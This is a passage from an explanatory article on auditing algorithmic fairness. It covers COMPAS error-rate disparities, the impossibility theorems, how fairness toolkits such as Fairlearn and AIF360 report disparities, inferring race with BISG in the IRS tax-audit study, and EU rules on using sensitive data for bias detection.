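|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 400 | 240 |
| All flags (80% correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 60 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 700 |
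| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The first group's false positive rate is more than twice the second's, although the classifier finds the same share of actual positives in both groups and its flags are correct equally often.

The COMPAS counts fit the formula exactly. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of three ratios: 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV, and 1.38 from the higher TPR. Treating the higher TPR as a separate bias would be a mistake, because a shared threshold tends to produce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tested a calibrated score on groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every common threshold, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

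Equalizing some of the COMPAS rates would have left others unequal. Chouldechova calculated that to match the white false positive rate with a PPV of 59.1%, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, rather than 28%. If the tool had instead had the white error rates for both groups, a higher-risk rating would have been correct for 70% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants, giving a judge reason to interpret the rating differently depending on race.

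### The impossibility results and their exceptions

Chouldechova's general result is that if groups have different base rates and equal PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. One exception is equal base rates, where the formula no longer requires the error rates to differ, although they may differ for other reasons. The other exception is usually given as perfect prediction, but for this version of the result, the classifier only needs to have no false positives. Its PPV is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some actual positives.

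Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with no threshold applied. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for actual positives in both groups, and the same average score for actual negatives in both groups. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

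A short argument shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If actual positives average a and actual negatives average b in both groups, then this equation has to hold for both base rates:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives a − b = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every actual positive must score 1 and every actual negative must score 0. Less extreme averages, such as a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, satisfy the equation when the base rate is 0.5. They fail when the base rate is 0.3, because the average score would then be 0.42.

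Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to human judgments of risk as well as to software. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) found that a classifier can be calibrated and still equalize one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate, but that doing so is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions.

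Demographic parity conflicts with the other requirements too. A group's rate of positive decisions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If every group has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the rate is 50% for a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 38% for a group with a base rate of 0.3. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* therefore recommends checking base rates before relying on demographic parity. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, so they can't have the same distribution in both groups if the base rates differ.

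Equalizing base rates in the data does not necessarily solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the team still found an absolute disparity of about 10% using audit-study data.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider changing the base rates. If people respond to incentives, an institution could first equalize error rates and then adjust fines or rewards until both groups behave alike, which would remove the conflict. But people who receive the same decision may then face different consequences because of their group.

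Researchers on educational and employment tests ran into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the debate has lasted because no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. Most criteria compare an average between groups, and two groups with different data can match on every listed average and still differ on another. The theorem counts any such difference as a violation, even one nobody would object to. It is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that every model treats someone unfairly.

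### Differences and ratios

Even after choosing a rate, an auditor has to choose how to compare it. Northpointe objected that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica repeated the analysis with high scores only and reported that the disparity in false positive rates was starker. That is true of the ratio, but the difference fell by about half:

| Scores counted as higher risk | Black FPR | White FPR | Difference | Ratio |
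|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| High only | 16% | 5% | 11 points | about 3 |

The difference reflects how many people the disparity affects. For every 1,000 defendants of each race with no new arrest, COMPAS wrongly rated about 210 more Black than white defendants under the broader definition and about 110 more under the narrower one. The ratio reflects relative risk and can reveal a lopsided burden when errors are rare. But unlike the size of the percentage-point difference, the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts mistakes or correct results. Among defendants with no new arrest, the share rated correctly was 0.72 times as high for Black as for white defendants under the broader definition and 0.88 times as high under the narrower one, which makes the narrower definition look fairer.

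Someone who wants to minimize the number of extra people harmed would probably prefer the difference between two groups' rates, while someone who thinks no group should face several times another's risk, even when both risks are small, would prefer the ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says this choice only seems harmless. If a report gives both groups' rates, readers can calculate either measure.

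### How to choose a measure

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, favor treating people with similar risks similarly. A decision-maker would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply a single threshold based on costs and benefits. They accept that this typically produces unequal error rates, and argue that equalizing the rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

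Error rates can be misleading. Suppose that police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed little risk, and that COMPAS had correctly rated them all low. The Black false positive rate would have fallen from 44.8% to 28.8%, much closer to the white rate. Yet the same 805 people would still have been rated wrongly, and another 1,000 would have been arrested.

Hardt and colleagues care more about who is harmed by poor predictions. If a lender knows little about a group, it will struggle to identify the members who would repay, and under a single threshold those people bear the burden. Equalized odds shifts some of that burden to the lender, which then has a reason to collect better data. But *Classification* reports that in an analysis of US credit scores, equalized odds was less profitable than a single threshold, though more profitable than demographic parity. Equalizing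 error rates also usually requires a separate threshold for each group, which many people regard as unfair in itself.

These positions are easier to reconcile than they may seem, because each is strongest in different circumstances. Hardt and colleagues' argument is most persuasive when a classifier has worse information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is stronger when the information is equally good and the base rates differ. Equalizing error rates then means treating people with the same risk differently, and better data would not remove the gap in error rates unless it made prediction nearly perfect.

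Penn and Patty point out that none of the statistical criteria specify whose errors matter or how much harm a mistake does. Asking what happens to people after a decision can often help an auditor. False positives deserve the most attention if a flag leads to jail, and false negatives if it leads to treatment that patients need. But in many systems both kinds of error are serious. A false negative in a bail decision may mean that a released defendant injures someone, and weighing that injury against another defendant's unnecessary detention is a moral judgment.

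Some researchers want to start from an explicit moral theory. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) chooses among the statistical measures in a given context by applying the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. This approach gives some support to worst-group performance as a measure, but the least advantaged group in society may not be the one for which a classifier is least accurate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that existing criteria often rest on unstated moral assumptions, and that earlier work unifying them considered only those that require equality between groups. It offers a framework for stating these assumptions and for building criteria on other ideas of justice.

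*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists further considerations, including legal limits and what the people affected see as fair, and cites several decision diagrams for choosing a measure. Such diagrams can clarify what a measure assumes, but not which assumption is right. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) concludes that most systems have to be unfair by at least one legitimate standard, so developers should choose deliberately and disclose the trade-offs.

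An auditor who reports only one measure decides for the reader which measure matters. ProPublica favored error rates, but it also published its data and the full counts for each group. This allowed Chouldechova to test Northpointe's claim on the same defendants and Barenstein to find the 998 people who should not have been in the data.

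## What the diagnostic software computes

With two groups and one threshold, as in the COMPAS data, an auditor can work out every fairness measure by hand. With more groups or measures, it is easier to use a toolkit, a software library that splits the results by group and calculates the measures. The main toolkits calculate the same basic rates but compare groups in different ways, so they can produce quite different summary figures from the same data.

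### One audit in Fairlearn

Fairlearn is a free Python library that began at Microsoft Research. Its main auditing component, MetricFrame, needs the true labels, the classifier's decisions, at least one column giving each person's group, and the measures to compute. Fairlearn's documentation has an example with five women and five men:

| | True labels | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
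| Men | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

MetricFrame computes each measure for everyone together and for each group, then compares the groups. One such measure is the selection rate, the share of people who get a positive decision.

| | Women | Men | Overall | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

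The selection rate does not depend on the true labels. Weerts notes in a code comment in *Group Fairness Metrics* that MetricFrame ignores these labels when computing it, although the user must still supply them.

By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's value from the highest and divides the lowest by the highest, without using a reference group. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures alone which group is worse off. Another setting compares each group with the overall value and reports the largest gap, which would halve the difference in selection rates here from 0.4 to 0.2.

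If the user supplies two group columns, MetricFrame reports on every combination. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* has an example that measures recall (the true positive rate) for 18 people with two attributes. Grouping them by the first attribute gives rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and grouping them by the second gives 0.5 for both groups. Grouping them by both attributes gives rates as low as 0 and as high as 1.

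That gap is almost meaningless, because each group with a rate of 0 or 1 has two members and only one actual positive. If the classifier had also missed the actual positive in the group with a rate of 1, it would have been worse, but the gap would have fallen to 0.67.

MetricFrame includes tiny groups in its comparisons just as it does large ones. For a combination of attributes with no members, it shows NaN ("not a number"). Fairlearn strongly recommends adding a count of each group's members, but this count can still be misleading for recall. Here it would be two, but recall depends only on the one member who is an actual positive. An auditor measuring recall should also count the actual positives in each group.

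The software reports confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain an estimate is, only when the user requests them. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* recommends treating any real-world figure without one "with suspicion", which would include MetricFrame's default output.

MetricFrame can also compare groups within categories. For example, a lender that expects approval rates to rise with income might want to compare racial groups only within each income band, and Fairlearn would then report a separate gap for each band. Fairlearn's documentation urges caution with this feature because past discrimination may have affected people's incomes, and comparing only people with similar incomes would hide that effect.

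### The same data in other toolkits

In IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and most of the software's comparisons are between those two. If the user lists several groups as unprivileged, these comparisons pool them and don't show the differences among them.

Aequitas, a 2018 auditing toolkit, divides each group's rate by a reference group's rate. The user can choose the reference group or have the software select one, such as the largest group.

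The table below applies these methods to the COMPAS false positive rates, which were 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The calculations use ProPublica's counts, with a higher-risk rating as the positive decision.

| Toolkit and setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, default difference | Highest minus lowest | 0.21 |
| Fairlearn, difference from overall | Largest gap from the overall 35.2% | 0.12 |
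| Fairlearn, default ratio | Lowest divided by highest | 0.52 |
| Aequitas, largest group as reference | White divided by Black | 0.52 |
| Aequitas, white defendants as reference | Black divided by white | 1.91 |
| AIF360, white defendants as privileged | Black minus white | 0.21 |
| AIF360, white defendants as privileged | Black divided by white | 1.91 |

All seven results describe the same disparity, and a report that gives only one of them should state the setting.

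AIF360 can also mislead auditors because it treats the "favorable" outcome as the positive one. Someone auditing COMPAS would naturally enter "low risk" as favorable. AIF360's false positive rate would then be the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk, which is 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. ProPublica called this the false negative rate. An auditor who overlooked the setting would wrongly report that white defendants had the higher false positive rate.

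Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, credit AIF360 with more than 71 measures. The choice is narrower than that suggests, since recall, sensitivity and true positive rate are three names for one calculation. One of its summary measures can also hide a serious problem:

average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR difference) + (TPR difference)]

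AIF360's average odds difference can be 0 even when the odds are unequal, although the documentation says that 0 indicates equality of odds. If the unprivileged group's false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher than the privileged group's and its true positive rate is 20 points lower, the classifier is worse for that group in both respects, but the two differences cancel and the result is 0. AIF360 also has a version that averages the absolute differences, which would give 0.2.

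### What each toolkit covers

| Toolkit | Intersections | Uncertainty | Search for groups | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Yes | Optional confidence intervals | No | June 2026 |
| AIF360 | Yes, if the user defines them | No intervals in its standard measures | Yes | April 2024 |
| Aequitas | Only if the user combines the columns first | Optional significance test | No | February 2026 |

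The release dates come from Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, which compares the toolkits as of June 2026. All three also include methods for reducing disparities. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) describes how Aequitas grew from an auditing tool into one for testing such methods.

Google's Fairness Indicators suits teams that already use its TensorFlow software. It computes error rates for the slices of data a user specifies, at several thresholds, and can add confidence intervals. Its latest release in Fairlearn's list is from June 2026. Google's What-If Tool is more interactive and lets a user edit a single case to see whether the prediction changes, much as in a paired test. Its latest release is from October 2021.

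SageMaker Clarify, now closed to new customers, measures bias in datasets and model predictions. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox builds on Fairlearn and took over Fairlearn's old dashboard. The toolbox's error analysis tool trains a decision tree to find combinations of features with high error rates. This can identify a high-error group that nobody thought to check, but the group may be unrelated to any protected attribute.

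An old release can still compute its metrics correctly, but it may stop running as the libraries it depends on change. The release notes for AIF360 (2024) include a fix for a feature that NumPy, a widely used Python library, had removed. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 fairness tools on GitHub and classified 32% as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived. More than half had gone inactive within three years, and projects from industry were generally the most stable. The classifications are estimates from a model trained on other software projects, so the exact shares are uncertain.

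### How people use the toolkits

Early research relied mostly on practitioners' opinions. Deng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh that compared six prominent toolkits and found gaps between what the toolkits offered and what practitioners needed. They also describe a study in which Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about a simulated scenario.

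Deng and colleagues instead observed practitioners who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant used the records of about 650 Portuguese students to build a model that predicted who needed tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud, and chose one to use. Eleven people completed the task. The team also ran a survey, in which 56 practitioners finished at least one section and 21 finished all of it.

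The participants wanted more help relating the measures to real situations and explaining results to non-engineer colleagues. They also wanted toolkits that were quick to learn and fitted into their existing work. Some misused the toolkits, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to how little time employers allow for fairness work. The participants already had some experience of fairness problems, so typical developers might well do worse.

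Choosing what to measure is difficult for experienced teams too. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) mentions an interview study of 33 AI practitioners from ten teams at three organizations. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance measures, identifying the groups to focus on and collecting suitable data.

In a newer study of non-engineers, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues built a dashboard showing four fairness measures for a system that suggests job vacancies. The candidates were artificial, with known biases built in, so the team could check participants' answers. The participants, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, each picked an attribute and tried to name the group that fared worst. Forty-two succeeded, fourteen were wrong, and fourteen answered too vaguely to count,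 mostly by giving an attribute such as gender when the task asked for a group such as women.

Understanding the measures did not predict success, probably because the dashboard made the worst-off group so easy to see that people could find it with little understanding of why it scored badly. The median score on a test of understanding was only 43% after people used the dashboard, up from 40% before. People familiar with fairness measures were more confident that they understood the dashboard, but did little better on the test.

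The study also contains a slip that shows how confusing these measures can be. It defines the impact ratio so that values below 0.8 suggest discrimination, but later describes the belief that a high ratio means fairness as a misunderstanding, even though that belief is roughly right under the study's definition.

### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Critics worry that a toolkit turns a difficult question into a pass mark, and some designs encourage this. According to *Understanding Output*, if the user sets a 20% tolerance, Aequitas' web report labels a group "fair" on a measure when the group's value is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. With Black defendants as the reference group, COMPAS would pass on positive predictive value (a ratio of 0.94) and fail on the false positive rate (0.52), so the labels would only repeat the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica.

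An audit's verdict can depend on whether the ratio compares groups' rates of mistakes or their rates of correct results. If only high scores count as higher risk, COMPAS fails on the false positive rate (a ratio of about 0.31) but passes on the true negative rate (about 1.13), even though the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate.

The 0.8 cutoff comes from the four-fifths rule in US hiring. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns of "one very common misuse" involving that rule. Weerts adds that satisfying a measure does not directly imply legal compliance.

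Defenders of toolkits can reply that without them there is often no check at all. With a few lines of code, an engineer can find that a classifier fails one group, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study also wanted to use the toolkits to learn about fairness. It is less clear how routine these checks have become. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that many public code projects using fairness toolkits exist simply for learning how the toolkits work.

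None of these studies compared similar teams with and without a toolkit, so they can't show whether toolkits add to careful thought or replace it. The arguments are still compatible, because they concern different parts of the output. A table of each group's results and size is useful, and teams are less likely to mistake it for a verdict on bias than they are a single label or score.

### Decisions left to the user

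Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* divides an assessment into four steps: identify the possible harms, identify the groups that might suffer them, quantify the harms, and compare them across groups. MetricFrame automates only the calculations in the last two steps. openresearch.amsterdam's *fairness handbook* also has analysts consider harms and groups before they choose a measure.

The tutoring task in Deng and colleagues' study shows how many decisions the toolkit leaves to its users. They have to decide whether it is worse to miss a student who needs help or to give a place to one who doesn't, because that determines which error rate matters most. They also have to choose whether to compare boys with girls, students by their parents' education, or both. The toolkit will accept any grade as the cutoff for needing a tutor, and it can't check whether grades are a good measure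 of need. If it reports that the model misses 30% of struggling students in one group and 20% in another, the school still has to judge whether that gap is acceptable and whether to change the model, hire more tutors or stop using the predictions.

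## Defining the groups and finding out who belongs to them

Fairlearn and the other toolkits can split results by any column of labels. Someone has to choose the categories and then find out which one each person belongs to. Either step can hide a disparity or distort its size. The second step is often harder because many organizations have no record of people's race.

### Choosing the categories

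The right categories depend on what the audit is for. An employer checking that it complies with discrimination law needs the classes named in that law, such as race, sex and religion. Census categories allow comparison with the general population. A skin-type scale, such as the one in *Gender Shades*, makes more sense for auditing a camera, which responds to the light a face reflects rather than to the person's ancestry. Some audits need local categories. A lender in India might have to compare castes, which the US census does not record.

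Convenience also affects which groups researchers compare. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use whichever attributes are already labeled, and that medical studies often compare only "white" with "non-white" patients.

Broad categories can hide large differences. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 6% of creditworthy white applicants, 25% of creditworthy Hmong applicants, and 5% of all other creditworthy Asian applicants. If Hmong applicants make up 2% of the creditworthy Asian group, the error rate for the whole group is 5.4%, so Asian applicants appear to fare better than white applicants. Similar differences can occur in real data. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2023 study of clinical risk models by Movva and colleagues, in which performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

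Finer categories quickly produce too many subgroups when attributes are combined. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 cells. An auditor who also wants results for each attribute alone, and for every combination of two, three or four attributes, has 3,124 subgroups to examine. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over the 1,024 cells, each cell would have about ten members, too few for a reliable error rate. Real populations are uneven, so many cells would be empty. But if the auditor ignores combinations, equal results on each attribute can hide poor results for people with a particular combination of attributes, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering.

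### Self-reports and judgments of appearance

Asking people is the most direct way to learn which group they belong to, and the only way to learn how they identify. But some people decline to answer, and they may differ from those who answer. For example, missing answers about race complicated an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics.

Image datasets usually get their group labels from annotators, who judge from a photograph. Their judgment is arguably the right label for studying how a system treats people who look a certain way. But it is a poor guide to identity, and annotators sometimes guess, as they did with the tiny figures in OpenImages.

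In November 2025, Sony AI, Sony's research arm, released an alternative called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people, who consented and were paid, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that the set covers 81 countries or regions and that participants received detailed information about the risks before agreeing. AIhub's interview with the project's leader, *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), describes FHIBE as the first public, globally diverse set of human images that is both based on consent and usable for testing bias on many kinds of vision task.

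The benchmark's participants described themselves, so an auditor has less need to guess which groups they belong to. Nature Asia reports that it has more self-reported information than the 27 existing datasets the team compared it with. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that it also covers differences in cameras and surroundings, such as lighting and distance. This should help auditors tell whether a product fails on certain people or on the conditions in which they were photographed, a question Buolamwini and Gebru could only partly answer.

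Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) reports that the work took three years and was difficult and expensive. The resulting dataset is still small for fine comparisons, with an average of about 25 people per country and fewer than two for each of the 1,024 cells above. It also can't help a bank or tax agency, which needs to know about the people in its own files.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

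Organizations in the United States that lack data on race often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used it because California, like most states, doesn't ask voters for their race when they register. The method starts from the racial makeup of the area where a person lives and adjusts it according to how common the person's surname is in each racial group:

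P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(surname given race) × P(race given area)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that 0.3% of Black people and 0.1% of everyone else have a certain surname. The calculation for two neighborhoods looks like this:

| | Area that is 20% Black | Area that is 60% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with this surname | 0.20 × 0.003 = 0.0006 | 0.60 × 0.003 = 0.0018 |
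| Not Black, with this surname | 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004 |
| Probability of being Black | 0.0006 / 0.0014 = 43% | 0.0018 / 0.0022 = 82% |

The real method usually distinguishes six categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native and mixed race (*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, 2024). A newer version also uses first names. If this person's first name were twice as common among Black people as among others, the 43% would rise to 60%.

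Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This is sometimes false. For example, Vietnamese surnames are more common among the Asian residents of a Vietnamese neighborhood than among those of a Chinese one. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, correct for this with voter lists, which show how common each surname is in each place.

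The input data also has weaknesses. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of minorities' rarer surnames. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, cites evidence that BISG does worse for younger people, possibly because the method relied on the 2010 census.

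### How errors in inferred race distort a gap

Assigning each person to the most likely group loses information. Everyone with the surname above in the first neighborhood would count as not Black, although 43% of them are Black. Auditors often weight people by probability instead, so that a person with a 43% chance of being Black counts as 0.43 of a person in the Black group and 0.57 in the non-Black group. They can also plot the outcome against the probability, fit a straight line, and take the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

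Both of these can go wrong even when the probabilities are accurate. Imagine two neighborhoods with 1,000 taxpayers each, the first 80% Black and the second 20% Black, and an auditor who knows only where people live. Consider two ways in which a tax agency might choose whom to audit:

| Whom the agency audits | True gap | Weighted estimate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, in both neighborhoods | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
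| 3% of everyone in the first neighborhood and 1% of everyone in the second | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |

In the first case, weighting counts some of the audits of Black taxpayers as audits of their non-Black neighbors, which shrinks the estimated gap. In the second, the straight line counts the whole effect of living in the first neighborhood as an effect of race, which inflates the estimated gap.

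Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, derived the size of each error for large samples:

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B given b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b given B)] / Var(b)

Y is 1 if the agency audits the taxpayer, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b is the taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the first formula is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The weighted estimate is the lower one if both are positive and the higher one if both are negative. If the signs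 differ, both estimates are too high or both are too low.

In practice, understating disparities seems to be the more common problem. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, report that BISG's errors are often correlated with the outcome and generally make disparities look smaller. Their correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That may be reasonable for many outcomes, but it would fail if an employer reacted to the surname itself.

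The usual confidence interval does not account for any of these errors. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the race probabilities, which are estimated from limited data, as *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out.

### Race and US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied these methods to data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't collect data on race. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and records of about 780,000 audits. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. The average probability was 12.2%, but only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more, so a 90% cutoff would have missed most Black taxpayers.

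By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

That range is valid only if both covariances are positive. To test this, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both were. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, as did a version that inferred race from location alone. The check matters because an earlier method that makes no such assumption could not establish which group the IRS audited more. An ordinary confidence interval also reveals little about the error that comes from uncertainty about race. The interval for the weighted estimate ran only from 0.81 to 0.82 points, while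 the two methods differed by half a point.

The comparison counted Hispanic and multiracial taxpayers as non-Black because of how people are classified in the name data, so readers can't tell from the headline figures whether the IRS audited Hispanic taxpayers more than white ones.

Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The disparity therefore can't be explained entirely by the fact that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. Unequal audit rates among claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the total gap in the team's main breakdown, though their share ranged from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing it.

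Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, since software selects most of these audits and race is not one of its inputs. At every level of underreported tax, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, so the gap can't be explained by Black claimants owing more. To find out why it exists, the team used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate different selection rules. The IRS says its main EITC program selects people who have claimed too much in credits. Simulated rules with that aim selected Black claimants more often than others, while rules designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often.

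The two selection rules pick out different claimants. Those who owe the most tend to have substantial undeclared business income and are disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appear to break the rules on who may claim a child, which leads to larger corrections to the credits. Switching targets would find more unpaid tax but require costlier audits, because business accounts are harder to check than a child's address. The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the simulations are strong evidence about the choice of target but weaker evidence about the software's details.

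Some of the remaining disparity may come from missing data. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, relays the IRS's explanation. The agency checks claims for children against records that often lack a parent's Social Security number, and these numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. That has probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

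Within months, in May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the main finding, and that the IRS would use inferred race only to study past audits and never to select new ones. In *Prepared Remarks* that September, Werfel (2023) announced far fewer mail audits of people claiming the EITC and similar credits, an updated scoring system, and two trials of new selection methods.

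The effect of these changes is less clear. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS regularly reviewed its automated selection system but didn't check it for unintended bias in the data and assumptions. TIGTA confirmed in May 2025 that the IRS had cut EITC audits sharply and had begun using a new scoring model. But the IRS had no results yet and had not defined what would count as success. TIGTA recommended that it do so, and the IRS agreed. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still fall most heavily on the people with the highest and lowest incomes. This doesn't show whether the racial gap has narrowed, because the gap in 2014 existed among people with similar incomes.

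### Sensitive data and European law

The tax case is a good argument for letting bias auditors use data on race, since an agency that ignored race when choosing whom to audit still produced a large disparity and couldn't see it in its own records. But a list of people's ethnicity, religion or health can leak, or be used for a purpose they never agreed to. To guard against this, European data protection law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to audit. Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the prohibition, because the result is still information about someone's ethnic origin.

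The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader one in July 2026. The new Article 4a also covers deployers (organizations that use AI systems) and providers of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licenses.

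All of them must meet the same six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
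- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and asked for a narrow exception with strong safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council then restored "strictly necessary".

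The final text makes more audits lawful but probably won't cause many to happen. It states that the exception creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for providers of systems that are not high-risk. It also doesn't oblige anyone to tell a company their ethnicity. Two of the conditions could hinder auditors. The ban on access by other parties seems hard to reconcile with an independent audit that needs individual records, although a company could still share summary results. Because a company must delete the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect the data again to check whether the correction lasted.

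### Groups for measuring and groups for repair

Alloula and colleagues show that the obvious remedy for a gap an audit finds between two groups, retraining the model with more attention to the group that does worse, can fail, or even do harm, when group membership is not what causes the errors.

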